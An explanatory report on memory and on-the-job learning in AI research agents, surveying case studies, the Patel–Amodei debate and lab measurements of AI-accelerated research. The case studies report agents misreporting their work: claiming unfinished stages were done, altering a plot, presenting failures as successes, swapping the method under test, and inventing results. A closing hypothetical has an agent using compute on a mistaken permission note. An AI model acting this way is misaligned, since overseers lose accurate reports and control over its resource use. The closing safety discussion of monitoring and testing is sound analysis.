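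His explanation is based on how transformers compute. To write one token, the model passes the text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can build only on the layers below it, so the first layer can't use what the last layer worked out about an earlier word. If understanding eigenvectors from scratch takes more sequential steps than the model has layers, a single pass isn't enough. A person who studies the textbook for weeks changes as she reads, so a sentence that meant nothing on Monday makes sense on Friday, whereas the model reads it with the same weights every time.

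One commenter replied that a model could work out what a matrix is, write a clear explanation, and read it on the next pass. The tokens it wrote would make the result of a full pass available to even its early layers. Byrnes answered that such notes are just another textbook, and if no textbook can explain eigenvectors to the model within one pass, its own notes can't either. The commenter maintained that reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations suited to its own layers, and to try another when one fails, though perhaps very inefficiently.

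Neither of them can say how many steps a new idea takes, or how many of those steps a good explanation can save. The number of layers does impose a limit, but whether it matters in practice depends on those numbers. Another commenter added that one pass can carry out at most about as many steps of gradient descent as the model has layers. This supports Byrnes for a single pass but leaves open what a model can do over thousands of passes.

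A few small experiments bear on whether a network with fixed weights can learn how to learn. Commenters pointed to transformers trained on the histories of other AI systems as those systems improved at a task. Byrnes asked whether any of these transformers had gone on to beat everything in the histories, as a real learner would. One commenter cited a graph as proof, then conceded that it didn't show this. Another trained a small network to imitate the UCB rule on bandit problems of 50 choices, and it kept learning correctly up to the hundredth choice. AssayFormer, the gene-screening model with fixed weights, also shows that a network can learn a useful way of learning. Both networks learn within a known kind of problem, whereas Byrnes is talking about inventing new concepts.

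He also cites everyday experience. Language models struggle most with unusual private codebases full of connected details, and people doing very original work report that models fall back on familiar ideas. These observations fit both his theory and simpler explanations, such as searches that miss the relevant file or long contexts that distract the model.

Others accept much of the argument but doubt that it matters much in practice. *When Memories Get Good* claims that context and written memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes, though its plan for training models to use such memory is an untested sketch. The commenter who defended notes made a related point, that AI research already has well-developed concepts and many promising ideas that need few new concepts. The example project would be such a case, because its researcher has to learn how one filter behaves and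 how noisy one score is, and nothing in the project is as foreign to the model as matrices would be to a model that had never seen one. Byrnes himself says his argument does not imply that language models can't become superintelligent.

Suppose someone wanted useful ideas about modern science from Talkie, a language model that lacks modern knowledge. They could train it on modern texts, or they could fill a context window of ten million tokens with accounts of recent discoveries. Most people would expect training to work much better, but nobody has tested this, and nobody has run Byrnes's linear algebra experiment either. A model like Talkie makes a version of that experiment possible. Researchers could give it textbooks in context from a field it knows nothing about, then set it new problems. They would also need to train a second copy on the same textbooks, because a weak model might fail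 the problems either way.

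## What happened when models ran research projects for weeks?

A few researchers have given a model with fixed weights a real project and recorded what it did. These records can show how memory problems combine over a whole project, which tests of one kind of memory at a time can't. A reader can often tell from them whether a bad decision came from something the model had lost, something it knew but did not use, or a rule that people had set for it.

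### One agent, one problem, ten weeks

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Aon Safdar and Mohamed Saadeldin of University College Dublin describe a run of about ten weeks in which a single frontier model, working through a command line, designed an image classifier. It tested about 100 ideas in about 150 training jobs, which used roughly 2,400 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour). A typical job took two and a half hours and the longest took six days. Training and queueing for a shared computing cluster took up about 90% of the ten weeks.

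The classifier was an unusual vision transformer. Most vision transformers cut a picture into patches and use attention to compare them. This one could use attention only to compare channels, the different features that the network computes across the whole picture. Most published recipes are written for the usual design, so the agent could not simply copy one.

The agent ran one experiment at a time:

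1. It read the research log and proposed a change to one variable, with a reason.
2. It edited the code or settings, checked the size of the network, and wrote a log entry before submitting the job.
3. It ended its turn, and a script prompted it again when the job finished.
4. It added the result to the log. If accuracy beat the best so far, it committed the change. Otherwise it restored the previous version.

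The work had four stages, which Safdar and Saadeldin call phases 1, 1b, 2 and 3. The accuracy figures below all come from 100-epoch training runs.

| Phase | Data set | Ideas accepted | Accuracy at the start | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CIFAR-10 (small pictures, 10 classes) | 36% | 69.67% | 95.10% |
| 1b | CIFAR-10 | 38% | 95.10% | 96.59% |
| 2 | CIFAR-100 (small pictures, 100 classes) | 32% | 81.34% | 83.37% |
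| 3 | ImageNet-1K (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 12% | 77.65% | 77.91% |

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by almost 27 points, but 21.4 of those points came from the first accepted idea, which added a feedforward layer to each attention block. Ordinary transformers already have these layers, so most of the gain came from adding a standard part to a weak starting design.

The agent then plateaued. From its 14th idea to its 42nd, only 6 of 29 succeeded, and together they raised accuracy from 94.11% to 95.10%. Most of that gain came from switching off two methods that blend training pictures together. The smallest accepted gain was 0.01 percentage points, or one picture in CIFAR-10's standard test set of 10,000. The agent later rejected another change with the same gain. Safdar and Saadeldin did not repeat every accepted experiment with other random seeds, so some of these improvements are probably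 due to chance.

The plateau ended after Safdar and Saadeldin gave the agent access to published papers and let it change the code as well as the settings. The share of ideas that changed code rose from 5% to 76%, and accuracy rose by another 1.5 points. They conclude that the range of actions open to the agent mattered most. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because they changed several things at once, as they acknowledge, and the success rate hardly changed.

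### What the log kept and what it lost

Apart from the code, the log was the agent's only memory between sessions. Each entry had seven fields: a title, the motivation, the published basis for the idea, the exact change, the expected cost, the result, and whether the agent kept the change. The log therefore included failed attempts that were no longer in the code. For example, the agent tried splitting attention into several heads early on and lost 1.13 points. It tried again much later, when the network was quite different, and lost 0.36 points. Both times it concluded that a single head works better for channels, although the usual advice for vision transformers is to use several.

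Safdar and Saadeldin once dropped the template to save tokens. They report that the agent's decisions became measurably worse, so they brought it back. They give no figures for the difference.

The log also grew too long for the agent to use well. At an assumed 500 tokens each, 110 entries would fill only about 55,000 tokens of a million-token window, so the problem was probably the model's difficulty using long texts, along with the provider's token limits. During phase 2 the researchers began requiring the agent to read the full log at the start of each session. They also had it write a short synthesis of what it had learned and rewrite it from time to time. They judged that this made later proposals more coherent. Keeping both a full log and a synthesis also worked best in the LabBook experiments.

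The most instructive loss happened when the project moved from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 and to a network almost four times as large. The agent kept using training settings it had chosen for the small problem, and several were wrong for the larger one.

| Setting | CIFAR-10, about 6 million weights | CIFAR-100, about 22 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup (blending pairs of training pictures) | Switching it off, with a related method, gained 0.68 points | Switching on a mild version gained 0.77 |
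| Label smoothing (training towards slightly less than full certainty) | Switching it off gained 0.13 | Switching it on gained 0.30 |
| Stochastic depth (skipping random layers during training) | Switching it off gained 0.46 | Switching it off lost 0.60 |

The agent retested these settings only after a person told it to tune the training again for the new scale. Other differences in how the two phases trained and tested the network may explain part of the reversal. The log entries recorded the size of the network, so the agent could have suspected a problem, but an entry that reads "no label smoothing, +0.13, accepted" looks like a general rule. Safdar and Saadeldin suggest attaching the data set, network size and training length to every finding, and automatically retesting the most important findings when any of these changes. The example project would need the same precaution, since the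 pair tuned the learning rate on a small test model before their main runs.

### Writing "pivot" and then not pivoting

In phase 3 the agent's best idea was a form of attention that needs less compute, adapted from a published method called Linformer. It raised accuracy by 0.26 points, though the network also grew from 22.2 to 26.6 million weights. The next five ideas were variations on this design, and all five failed. The agent wrote lines such as "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family" in its entries, then proposed another variation on its next turn. The sixth idea used a different mechanism but lost 0.52 points, and Safdar and Saadeldin stopped the project there.

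The agent hadn't forgotten anything in this case, because it had just written down the right conclusion. It also had the original brief, which listed directions such as testing several random seeds and learning from a larger network, but it never tried these on its own. After a bold idea failed, it usually went back to small changes for several turns, even when its instructions allowed another bold attempt.

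Some of this caution came from the workflow, which kept a change only if it immediately beat the best result so far. This is hill-climbing, and it does not let an agent combine two ideas that fail separately, or develop an earlier design that might later overtake the current one. Any agent that followed the rule would look timid. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of the caution to the rule, and the retreat after failures and the reliance on well-known papers to the model. This is their interpretation of one run, not an experimental result. The long log of similar experiments may also have contributed, as Smith suspected of his agents' contexts, but we can't tell from this run.

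A practical way to sort the failures is to ask whether the agent had the information it needed when it made the decision.

| What happened | Did the agent have the information? | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals became less coherent as the log grew | In the log, but it did not use it well | Memory |
| Decisions got worse without the template | Partly | Memory |
| Small-scale settings carried over to a larger network | Yes, though not marked as a limit | Memory and judgement |
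| Five variations in a row on an exhausted idea | Yes, it had written that it should stop | Judgement, and a rule that rewards small steps |
| No return to an earlier design | Yes, in the Git history | Workflow |
| Acceptance of a one-picture gain | Yes | Workflow, which set no threshold for noise, and judgement |

### What people had to do

Safdar and Saadeldin listed every intervention. They left the choice of experiments and the code to the agent, but they steered the project a good deal.

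| When | What they did |
|---|---|
| Start of phase 1 | Wrote the research question, limits, budget and workflow |
| During phase 1 | Told the agent to end its turn after submitting a job instead of checking the queue |
| Before phase 1b | Gave it access to papers, required a published basis for each idea (or a statement that it had none), and allowed changes to the code |
| Before phase 2 | Raised the size limit, moved to harder data, and told it to tune the training again |
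| During phase 2 | Pointed out a plateau and asked for changes to the structure of the network |
| During phase 2 | Required a full reading of the log and introduced the synthesis |
| Before phase 3 | Required bold ideas and a check of their novelty, and listed five example directions |
| Start of phase 3 | Moved to ImageNet-1K, with a short test for screening ideas and a longer one for confirming them |
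| End of phase 3 | Stopped the project |

The agent later tried versions of all five example directions. The researchers also spent one to two hours a day watching for problems while the project was active, which would total 50 to 100 hours if they did so every working day. They found, for example, that the agent had misread queued jobs as running and had tried to train on a computer meant only for logging in. They fixed most such problems with new instructions or small protective scripts.

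The study covers one run of one agent on one problem, so it is better evidence about the kinds of failure that occur over ten weeks than about how often they occur. It includes no comparison with a human researcher given the same problem and computers, who might also have hit a plateau, or with a run without the log.

### Notes that carry an error forward

Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, worked much more closely with a model over a shorter period. In the last two weeks of December 2025, he had Claude Opus 4.5 carry out a particle physics calculation, which he directed only through text prompts. The calculation concerned the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles produced when electrons and positrons collide. The standard approximation breaks down at one value of the C-parameter, where it produces a spike that can't be real. The finished paper, *Resummation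 of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (2026), derives a formula that removes the spike.

In *Vibe physics*, a guest post on Anthropic's website, Schwartz explains that he organised the memory first because he knew language models lose track of long projects. Claude, GPT and Gemini each drafted a plan, and he had the models merge the plans into 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude wrote one detailed file for each task and one summary for each stage, and read its earlier summaries before starting the next task. Harvard Physics puts the whole project at 270 sessions and about 36 million tokens, an average of roughly 133,000 tokens a session. A model with a window of a few hundred thousand tokens could therefore do the work, as long as the files carried information from one session to the next.

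| What went wrong | What the files contained | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude announced that the first stage was finished after 7 of its 14 tasks | The full list of tasks | Schwartz |
| A crash in the second stage wiped the context | Summaries of the finished tasks | Schwartz, who restarted it with smaller steps |
| The draft paper left out results, and some of its formulas did not match the notes | The missing results and the other versions | Claude, once Schwartz told it to compare the files one by one |
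| Claude went back to textbook conventions | The conventions chosen for this project | Schwartz |
| Claude left one source of error out of a plot and smoothed the curve | Nothing that exposed the change | Schwartz |
| The central formula was wrong | The same wrong formula | Schwartz, after hours of checking |

The files either prevented a larger loss or made a repair possible for the first four problems, but they made the last one worse. Claude had copied the central formula from a different physical system without adapting it, and the later calculations started from that formula. Schwartz also missed the mistake at first because the formula looked natural. After he told Claude which part was wrong, it derived a correct version and redid the work that depended on it.

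Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check Claude's calculations. They caught some errors, but in a few places all three models missed the same terms. Claude needed Schwartz to tell it which standard checks to run, although it could do each one in about five minutes. Knowing which checks to run is closer to the judgement in project memory than to the facts, and Schwartz learned it over his career, not in these two weeks.

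Schwartz estimates that the project would have taken him three to five months alone and one to two years with a second-year graduate student. This is one expert's estimate, published on the website of the company that makes the model. He deliberately chose a problem he was confident he could solve himself, so the case doesn't show what would have happened if nobody had known enough to reject the first formula.

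### Four attempts with less supervision

In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra tried to automate more of the research process. Gemini 2.5 Pro planned and evaluated the research, and Claude Code ran the experiments. Both used models from 2025. Each project had its own folder, where agents left their ideas, plans, code and results for one another. Three of the four projects failed.

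| Project | What went wrong | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Training game-playing agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners | The coding agent kept going back to an abandoned software library after it had received instructions to use another | Trehan and Chopra |
| Planning with a learned simulation of the environment | Training completed under 1% of its steps in an hour, so the agent replaced the method under test with a simpler one | The evaluation agent |
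| Training such a simulation on what a vision model perceives | The comparison system received zeros instead of real rewards and scored 95% below published results | The coding agent found the zeros, and the evaluation agent rejected the experiment |
| Detecting attempts to break a chatbot's safety rules from inconsistent answers | The agent described faulty output as a success | Trehan and Chopra |

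Several smaller losses were failures of memory. The coding agent made up new settings for its experiments instead of reading them from the plan, and it called functions in ways that no longer matched their definitions from earlier in the project. When writing the paper, the agent relied on recent files and skipped the original idea, so the paper read like a list of experiments with no motivation. Trehan and Chopra responded by including a file of fixed settings in every task and adding a log entry for every session. These changes helped, but the growing number of files then became a problem.

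The logs could also be misleading. At first the evaluation agent relied on the coding agent's reports, which tended to present failed experiments as successes. Trehan and Chopra concluded that an evaluator should look at the raw output.

The fourth project succeeded partly because it changed direction. Its method for detecting attacks did not work, and an agent assigned to choose the next step changed the research question to why the method had failed. The resulting paper was one of 48 accepted from 254 valid submissions to Agents4Science, a conference that required AI systems as first authors. The agent in Dublin wrote that it should make a similar change but didn't do so. Giving that decision to a separate agent may help, but the agent in Trehan and Chopra's study seldom had the chance to make it because they ended most of the failed experiments themselves. They had also picked the fourth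 idea because it looked easy to carry out.

### Good engineering, rejected papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested stronger models on two questions with no published answers. Each was the central question of a paper that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. One was whether researchers can control a chatbot's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was how to detect, without labelled data, that a model for tabular data has become less accurate. An agent worked on each question for six days and wrote a paper, which the original researchers then reviewed as they would a conference submission.

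Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness, and had $3,000 for model use, a separate allowance of GPU time, web access, and a research log. The research team intervened three times: to repair a fault in the harness, to extend the original five-day deadline by a day, and to ask for a more readable draft.

The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, and repaired rented GPU machines that kept crashing. Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, and the main agent caught every case. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed twelve collaborators beforehand, and most expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

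The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. On the table question, the agent tried six approaches and abandoned them all within 14 hours. It then argued that no approach based on the model's internal workings could succeed, which Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called "a huge leap". On the personality question, the agent had set aside 42 hours for exploring ideas but settled on one after five hours. Neither agent spent half of its $3,000.

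An AI reviewer that saw only each agent's finished paper never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. On the table question, it warned that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage". Both agents added caveats and narrowed their claims in response, but neither started again with a new approach.

Other failures look more like lost memory. Early in the run, the agents acknowledged the rules on how long to explore, but they later ignored them. Both papers went over the nine-page limit, and one agent never used its single credit for the strongest outside reviewing tool. Kirgis and colleagues blame at least some of these failures on compaction and the general decline of accuracy in long contexts.

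They acknowledge the test's weaknesses. It covers two questions, the reviewers knew AI had written the papers, and each reviewer had already answered the question in a different way. Some members of the core team are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which could affect how they read the logs. The team released the reviews, logs and other materials so that others can check.

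### Would better memory have rescued these projects?

In the runs by Kirgis and colleagues, the fault in OpenClaw forced the harness to reset the session 14 times on the table question and 5 times on the personality question. After each reset, the agent received a short note about the error and had to resume its work from the project files. If lost context had been the main problem, the run with 14 resets should have done much worse. It scored 1 and the other run scored 2, but both papers were clear rejections and failed in much the same ways. This suggests that the files contained most of what the agents needed to continue, though the evidence is weak because there was only one run on each of two different questions.

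A second run on the table question gives some evidence about whether the agents simply forgot their instructions. It used GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with nearly all the instructions in one file that the model reread on every turn. The agent still ran experiments too small to support its conclusions, produced badly formatted figures and contributed nothing new. It also spent its $3,000 in just over two days. Its one clear improvement was finding and using data that had changed in the real world, whereas the earlier agents had relied almost entirely on artificial changes.

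Kirgis and colleagues also cite a test by Epoch AI in which Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played a complicated board game. Each could write down lessons in a scratchpad, but none improved over 30 attempts.

Perfect recall would probably have prevented the skipped tasks, the broken page limits and the made-up settings. It would not have corrected Schwartz's wrong formula, since the formula was in the notes. It probably would not have prevented the five variations in Dublin either, since the agent had just written that it should do something else.

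In the runs by Kirgis and colleagues, both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within the first ten hours, before either project had much history to remember or learn from. A researcher who avoids that mistake on the first day relies on experience from earlier projects. Neither better notes on the current project nor training the model on that project's record can supply that experience.

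## Does the lack of learning on the job limit the automation of AI research?

People who doubt that AI will soon automate AI research often build their case on the experience that researchers gain at work. The full argument has three premises:

1. Research that lasts for weeks needs knowledge and judgement that build up during the work.
2. A model with fixed weights can't build them up.
3. The gravest dangers, such as AI systems that design ever more capable successors faster than people can check them, arise only after AI has automated AI research.

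If the first two hold, current models can't automate research. If all three hold, they can't pose those dangers either.

Few people defend the whole argument. Dwarkesh Patel makes the best-known case that models need to learn on the job, but he also wrote that preparing for a dangerous superintelligence in 2028 "still makes a lot of sense". Dario Amodei thinks models with fixed weights may already learn enough. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that automating AI research requires learning as efficiently as people do. METR questions whether the danger would arise only after full automation.

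### Patel's case

Patel set out his view in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He had spent more than a hundred hours building language-model tools for podcast tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips to post. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks. They did not improve with practice, whereas his human editors did, because the editors noticed small things and thought about what the audience liked.

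He compared working with a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and writing instructions for the next, who then has to play Charlie Parker without any practice. The comparison works best for skills that people can't put into words, but much of what researchers learn during a project, such as why the eighth run crashed, can be written down in a sentence.

His example from programming is closer to research. Claude Code would often undo an optimisation that he and the model had worked hard on, because the summary written at compaction left out the reason for it. The 0.9 cut-off in the example project could be undone in the same way, and a better log would protect it. Patel expected text summaries to work even less well outside software. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person.

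Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, applied the argument to AI research. Some people expect companies to build an automated AI researcher and then have a million copies of it work out how models can learn from experience. Patel found this "super implausible", because the automated researcher would have to solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century, and do so without a child's ability to learn.

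He also pointed to the companies' spending on practice environments in which models learn to use web browsers and Excel. He saw no point in this spending if models will soon pick up such skills at work. In his view, people are valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for every small part of their job. He described a biologist who had to judge whether dots on her slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher assured her that a model could easily learn this. Patel objected that another laboratory prepares its slides differently and would need another training programme.

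### Amodei's reply

In his February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei said that training and in-context learning together might be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", though he didn't know for sure. Training gives a model much broader knowledge than any person has, and he thinks this alone might make models better than people at everything. In-context learning partly substitutes for learning on the job, though he called it "a little weaker and a little short term". He pointed out that a person would need days or weeks to read a million words. Anthropic was also working on continual learning, and he saw a good chance of solving it within a year or two.

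His "days" are about right for a million-token window that holds only text, so in-context learning over a longer project depends on notes.

Amodei also said that the practice environments are not meant to teach every skill separately. GPT-1 trained on a narrow set of texts and generalised poorly, while GPT-2 trained on a broad sample of the internet and began to generalise. He expects models to generalise in the same way as practice environments become more varied. If he is right, the companies' spending on these environments doesn't show that they have given up on learning at work.

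Amodei and Patel disagreed most clearly about programming. Amodei said he seldom hears users complain that Claude Code doesn't know their codebase or hasn't worked at the company for a year. Patel replied that AI has progressed quickly at programming because the codebase is an external memory, which most other jobs lack. Amodei thought this supported his own view, because if a model can read in its context what a new employee needs six months to learn, then context is enough for that job.

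For AI research, Patel's point probably supports Amodei's view. AI researchers work in code and their experiments leave logs and scores, whereas hardly anyone writes down what a video editor knows about an audience. But the code, logs and scores leave out much of a project's knowledge, such as the reason for the cut-off, unless somebody adds it, and some of the judgement may not fit in a file at all. AI research seems to lie between programming and video editing, so neither man's favourite example settles the question.

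Patel also wanted to see the gains in companies' output. He cited METR's trial, in which developers took longer with AI but believed it saved them time. Amodei replied that Anthropic was under too much commercial pressure to fool itself. Patel then asked why, if the gains were so large, the leading companies kept overtaking one another. Amodei estimated that coding models now gave an overall speed-up of 15% to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. He said the 5% gain had been too small to matter and the advantage was only starting to grow.

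### Must an AI researcher learn as people do?

In his reply to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Greenblatt agreed with much of it, including the date of around 2032, but disagreed with Patel's claim that reinforcement learning can't resemble the way people learn. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and that an AI could do the same. In his view, models are worse than people at judging their own work, especially when they are also trying to score well on that judgement, and they learn less from each example. He thinks both gaps are differences of degree and are shrinking.

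He also thought that something other than learning held AI back on most useful tasks. In mid-2025, agents couldn't match a programmer who had three hours, and he attributed this to poor planning and confusion. Agents have improved a great deal since. The six-day projects that Kirgis and colleagues ran partly support him, because the agents went wrong on the first day. But those agents lacked judgement that people acquire over a career, so the result also supports Patel's view.

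Greenblatt expects AI to automate AI research before it learns as efficiently as the best people, based on a rough calculation. He estimated that a human brain does about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and he expected training runs of 10²⁷ operations soon, which is more than 3,000 lifetimes. If an AI learned as much as the best people do from the same amount of computing, a single training run of that size would make it vastly superhuman. Companies can make up for inefficient learning by building many practice environments, training on far more data than a person ever sees, and copying a skill to every user once one model has learned it. Greenblatt's forecast doesn't show that these methods will be good enough for research.

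Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the forecast *AI 2027*, made a similar argument in his reply to the essay. He expects models to become superhuman programmers first, which would speed up research on learning and lead to flexible learning on the job later the same year. He gave such learning a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date. *AI 2027* describes a clumsy version first, in which a company retrains its model every week and later every day, partly on data from its work. Cursor already does something like this with its coding model.

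Patel's December essay rejects this order of events. The dispute is over whether a system that learns poorly can design one that learns well. The idea isn't contradictory, since engineers often build machines that do things the engineers can't. The practical problem is testing. A program can check within minutes whether a change makes training faster, so a model that only searches could make progress that way. Checking whether a new method helps a model learn over months may itself take months.

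Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thinks researchers overestimate the problem. Transformer quotes him calling continual learning "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", meaning a puzzle so tempting that it distracts researchers. He expects larger versions of current systems to learn in a way that is indistinguishable from human learning. The gene experiments offer some support, since Sonnet 4.6 learned from its results with fixed weights and its predecessor barely did. But larger models haven't removed the problem so far. None of the three frontier models in Epoch's board-game test improved over 30 attempts, even with a scratchpad.

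*Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series of posts on the forum LessWrong, takes a position between Patel and Lambert. It notes that AI agents together gain research experience much faster than any one person, yet they are still not as good at whole research projects as capable people become after years of practice. The series makes a strong case that some of this learning requires changes to the weights, because models do poorly when their context contains many connected new ideas. Byrnes makes a stronger version of this claim. But the series treats continual learning as a matter of degree and counts instruction files such as CLAUDE.md as an early form. It also accepts that major advances may not need a breakthrough in learning.

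Developers replace a model's weights every few months, and a new release can train on what earlier versions did and then read the notes they left. The notes therefore don't have to contain a whole career's experience. So the claim that a model can't build up judgement is weaker than it looks for a project of several months, though it still mostly holds for a three-week project.

### What the laboratories have measured

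In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. But according to Help Net Security, a computer security news site, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours. That figure doesn't show whether they intervened to restore lost information, correct a bad choice or fix a fault in the tools.

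Anthropic published a more detailed measure the same month, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how it reached the number:

1. Claude drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July.
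2. It grouped the tasks into 542 categories at several levels of detail and investigated how people and AI had done them.
3. A separate copy of Claude rated each on a six-level scale from Epoch AI, which runs from no AI to full autonomy.

The 26% figure refers to the level at which the AI does most of the task from a high-level instruction and a person supervises. More than 90% of the work reached at least the level of collaboration, and none of it was fully autonomous. The obvious weakness is that Claude rated its own contribution, and the procedure included no human rating to check it against.

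Having AI lead more tasks need not make research faster, so Anthropic's safety policy has a separate threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets it when its models are improving, or about to improve, at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. In its early November prospectus for investors, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. By its own account, then, it had not yet found a sustained twofold speed-up, even with Claude leading a quarter of the work.

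Outside researchers published a higher estimate in the same week. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a team spent about 11 weeks reviewing internal data, including scores of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports the main result, that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved on an index of benchmark scores 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

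The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, and tentatively credited about 80% of it to AI. The benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may have been slower. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

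Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, reads the report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more six weeks earlier, in the safety report on Claude Opus 5.5, and that Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

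Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported with an earlier model a few months before. These are informal self-reports, and METR's own trial showed how wrong such reports can be. Even if the figure were accurate, it would fit with a much smaller gain for the company. Amdahl's law, which Amodei mentioned in the interview, gives the overall gain when AI speeds up only part of the work:

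overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a / s)

Here a is the share of the work that AI speeds up and s is how many times faster that share becomes. If half the work goes 12 times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole goes 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12), or about 1.85 times as fast. This is close to METR's 1.9, though the match may be a coincidence. Even if the faster half took no time at all, the whole would go only twice as fast, because the other half would still take as long as before.

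What remains probably includes waiting for experiments and deciding which to run, and some of those decisions depend on project memory. None of the published figures separates the waiting from the deciding. The figures also describe people and AI working together, and people supply much of the memory. A researcher who supervises Claude knows why the cut-off is 0.9 and which results to ignore. A task can therefore count as led by Claude even though a person kept track of the project from one week to the next. The measurements show that companies can speed up AI research without solving continual learning, but they are weak evidence about whether an agent could do a long project alone.

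METR concluded that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this could change soon. METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithmic progress, data, and the computing power for training and experiments, and found no convincing evidence of one that would take effect within a year. It did not list project memory as a separate bottleneck, though a serious lack of it would presumably slow algorithmic progress. METR also warned that its view had changed during the assessment and that it might have missed some bottlenecks.

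Forecasts have also moved earlier. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had expected AI systems to be able to build themselves by the end of 2028 but now thinks 2027 is more likely, according to *Inteligența artificială își face urmași* (Vlădescu, 2026). Clark has better access to the facts than most forecasters, but he also has a stake in the company.

### Does the danger wait for full automation?

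Even if the sceptics are right that a model with fixed weights can't run a research project alone, the conclusion about safety also depends on the premise that serious danger begins only with full automation. That premise is probably the weakest part of the argument.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examines a risk report Anthropic published in February, raises the possibility that AI will greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it, and that this could add to the same threat. If AI doubles the pace while people still make the main decisions, two years of progress in capabilities will take one. Companies and governments will then have half as long to prepare, unless AI speeds up their work too. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, told readers of METR's assessment that the speed of progress determines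 how quickly the risks grow.

A speed-up could also compound, since faster research produces better models, which speed up research further. Cotra argues that if this happens, an extrapolation she herself calls naive leads to superintelligence within a year. Amdahl's law is one reason to doubt it, since work that AI can't speed up limits the total speed-up. The lack of learning on the job could contribute to that limit. But it would have to slow research a great deal to rule out the danger, and AI has apparently sped up research twofold, or nearly so, without learning on the job.

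### What written memory changes for safety

Text memory affects safety even if it never lets an agent do a whole project alone. Before release, developers can run a model through thousands of automated scenarios to look for bad behaviour. After three months on a project, the weights are the same, but the agent also reads three months of notes before it acts. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of the LessWrong series, explains why testing with such notes is difficult. Developers could generate an artificial memory of the same length, but imitating how real events lead to one another over months would be much harder. They could instead retest the agent at intervals, but this would be expensive.

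*LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* contrasts a harmless note about which folder reports belong in with an agent learning to hide its actions. Ordinary mistakes in notes can matter too. Suppose the researcher in the example project wonders aloud whether the pair could borrow another group's idle chips, and the agent writes down that they may. In one experiment, personal-assistant agents recorded most unconfirmed proposals as settled facts, so this mistake is plausible. Three weeks later, a new session might take the chips, believing it had permission, and a test with an empty notebook would not have revealed the problem.

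In this example, someone can find the false note, delete it and restart the agent. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* argues that a person can remove a harmful document that a system retrieves, but a system that has changed its weights for six months is no longer the model that passed the tests. Transformer quotes the computer scientist Yejin Choi warning that earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore" for models that keep learning after release.

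Text memory also lets a safety team monitor what an agent saves, in addition to its actions and written reasoning, and a filter can block an entry before it reaches a later session. Removing all the notes restores the model that developers tested. The LessWrong series expresses cautious optimism that tests before release will remain useful for agents that learn only through a limited amount of text.

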